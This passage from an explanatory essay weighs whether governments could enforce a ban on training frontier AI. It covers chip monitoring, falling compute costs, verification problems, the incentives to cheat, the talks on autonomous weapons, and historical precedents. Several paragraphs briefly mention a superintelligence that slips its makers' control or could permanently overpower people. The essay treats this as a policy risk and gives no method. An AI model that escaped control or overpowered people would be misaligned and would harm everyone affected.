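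Finished models are much harder to control than chips. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and even the largest, at about a terabyte, fit on a pocket-sized drive. A government trying to recall one would face the same problem American officials had with copies of PGP abroad.

Finally, most of these rules depend on a judgement that companies could dispute. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might split one large advance into several small ones to avoid it. The treaty's numerical limits are clearer, but someone would have to lower them as methods improved, and each reduction would hurt companies that had planned around the old limit.

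### The shrinking means of restraint

Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, argued in August 2026 that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they should. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments can monitor a small number of huge data centres far more easily than every small computer cluster in the world, so Barnett argued that they need to act before anyone trains a dangerous model.

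Deleting the dangerous model afterwards would not solve the problem. Developers normally make many copies during training, and there is no reliable way to prove to a rival government that none has survived. If the model can do AI research, anyone with a hidden copy could use it to make further progress.

Meanwhile, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose that training a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how long it would take before training a model that capable fits under the treaty's upper limit, and before someone could train it in a year on 16 H100s.

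| Yearly reduction | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 |

A government could lower the limit, but it would eventually have to monitor very small clusters. Barnett therefore thinks a ban lasting more than a few months would also need some restrictions on research. These may be the hardest part of the ban to verify, because a researcher can work on a better training method almost anywhere. Few people can now advance the most capable AI, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. Such disappearances will be less revealing as AI takes over the research. The evaluation organisation METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

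Some of the changes Barnett describes would be reversible. A government could reduce the political influence of AI companies or change its mind about admitting inspectors. But nobody can withdraw a published training method, and probably nobody could withdraw a released model. There may also be no clear warning before an advance makes control impossible, so he recommends preparing early.

Most of the preparations he recommends stop short of a ban. Governments could locate large stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also require companies to report what their most capable models can do. These steps would be useful for milder rules too, so a government could take them without favouring a treaty.

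Another of his recommendations, restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to keep chip production concentrated, could backfire. Concentration would leave fewer factories to watch, but the restrictions would give excluded countries a reason to build their own industry, as Britain's ban on machinery exports did. China is the most important of these countries, and the treaty could not work without it. Amodei's plan has a similar tension, because he wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

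### What would help a ban hold

AI still has some features that made other bans easier to enforce. A handful of factories produce nearly all high-end AI chips, and they depend on equipment and memory from a few suppliers. CFC production was also concentrated, which helped governments regulate it. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and investigators can look for them in satellite images. A secret training run at a declared data centre would be harder to detect, so the draft treaty puts inspectors inside.

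Few organisations can currently train frontier models, and most are American or Chinese. The two governments could therefore put most of a ban in place themselves, but they could not maintain it alone. Cooperation between rivals has a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other.

A restriction on AI research would also be easier to tolerate if people could keep using existing AI. Today's models may be an adequate substitute for banned ones for a company that wants help with its accounts or software, but they are a much worse substitute for a government that hopes for a decisive military advantage.

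The danger to the violator could matter most in whether a ban holds, because a country that secretly builds superintelligence might lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else. Suppose that secret success is worth 9 points to a government, continued restraint is worth 3, and losing control is worth −100. If its leaders put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent, cheating is worth about 8 points, more than restraint. If they put it at 10 per cent, cheating is worth about −2, and they should refrain even if nobody would catch them.

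Leaders would have to believe the higher figure, and they disagree about it. Scher and colleagues think AI is on course for disaster, while Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Every commander could see the harm when gas blew back at Loos, but nobody has seen the loss of control that the treaty is meant to prevent, and a ban might come too late if leaders wait to see it. Even leaders who accept the danger may go ahead if they expect a rival to build the same system anyway.

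### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more time discussing a narrower restriction on the use of AI in weapons. Since 2017, government experts have held formal talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the 1980 convention that also produced the protocol on blinding lasers. Many governments want to ban systems that people cannot adequately control and to regulate the rest. These rules would restrict how armies use AI but would barely affect research on more capable models.

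A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A drone might attack under remote control one day and select its own target the next, after a software change that outsiders couldn't see. Remote control is a fairly good substitute for autonomy until the enemy jams the radio link, which is when an army would most want the drone to act alone.

The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty, and decisions under the 1980 convention require consensus. The November 2026 meeting ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist reported. Supporters could still negotiate one outside the convention, as happened with landmines, but probably without the countries building the most advanced systems.

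### Rival readings of the history

Erdil and Besiroglu treat Britain's failure to keep its industrial machinery at home as a warning about AI. They argue that countries have strong reasons to adopt a technology that greatly increases growth, and that restrictions tend not to last. But they count the strength of governments' response among the main uncertainties in their forecast. The British case is also weaker support for their argument than it first appears. The export ban probably caused some delay at first, and Britain was trying to deny foreigners a machine that its own mills used every day, whereas a treaty would restrain every member's developers, so no member would see another grow rich from the banned technology unless somebody cheated.

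The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against non-proliferation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they think governments could enforce non-proliferation only with drastic measures. It would also concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failure or misuse of power would then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening defences, such as software security, that work no matter who has the technology. Their argument is persuasive for models that people can already run cheaply, but less so for frontier training, which still takes enormous data centres. The deeper disagreement is about superintelligence, because better defences would not help much against a system that could permanently overpower people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will develop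 that way.

Maas draws the more hopeful lesson that people have given up many tempting technologies and forgotten that they did. His best evidence for AI is that many governments considered nuclear weapons and then stopped, even though those weapons promised real power. But many of those governments had an ally with nuclear weapons, and so far no country can promise another equivalent protection against superintelligence. Most of his other cases involved far less money or military advantage.

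Critics object to the nuclear comparison. A government can lock up and weigh enriched uranium, but an AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Nuclear weapons also have almost no civilian use, while people use the same AI model to write software, study diseases and plan attacks. Governments built the first bombs, whereas private companies lead in AI and can lobby against limits. These differences make the Baruch Plan a poor blueprint for AI, but its central difficulty would arise again: neither side would stop first without proof that the other had stopped.

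The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Like enrichment plants, chip factories are expensive and scarce, and inspectors can count what they produce. Asilomar is a closer precedent for AI researchers, who could agree not to run an experiment that no one has done yet. But the biologists of 1974 put off a small part of their work for a few months, while AI developers would be giving up the main purpose of their companies for much longer.
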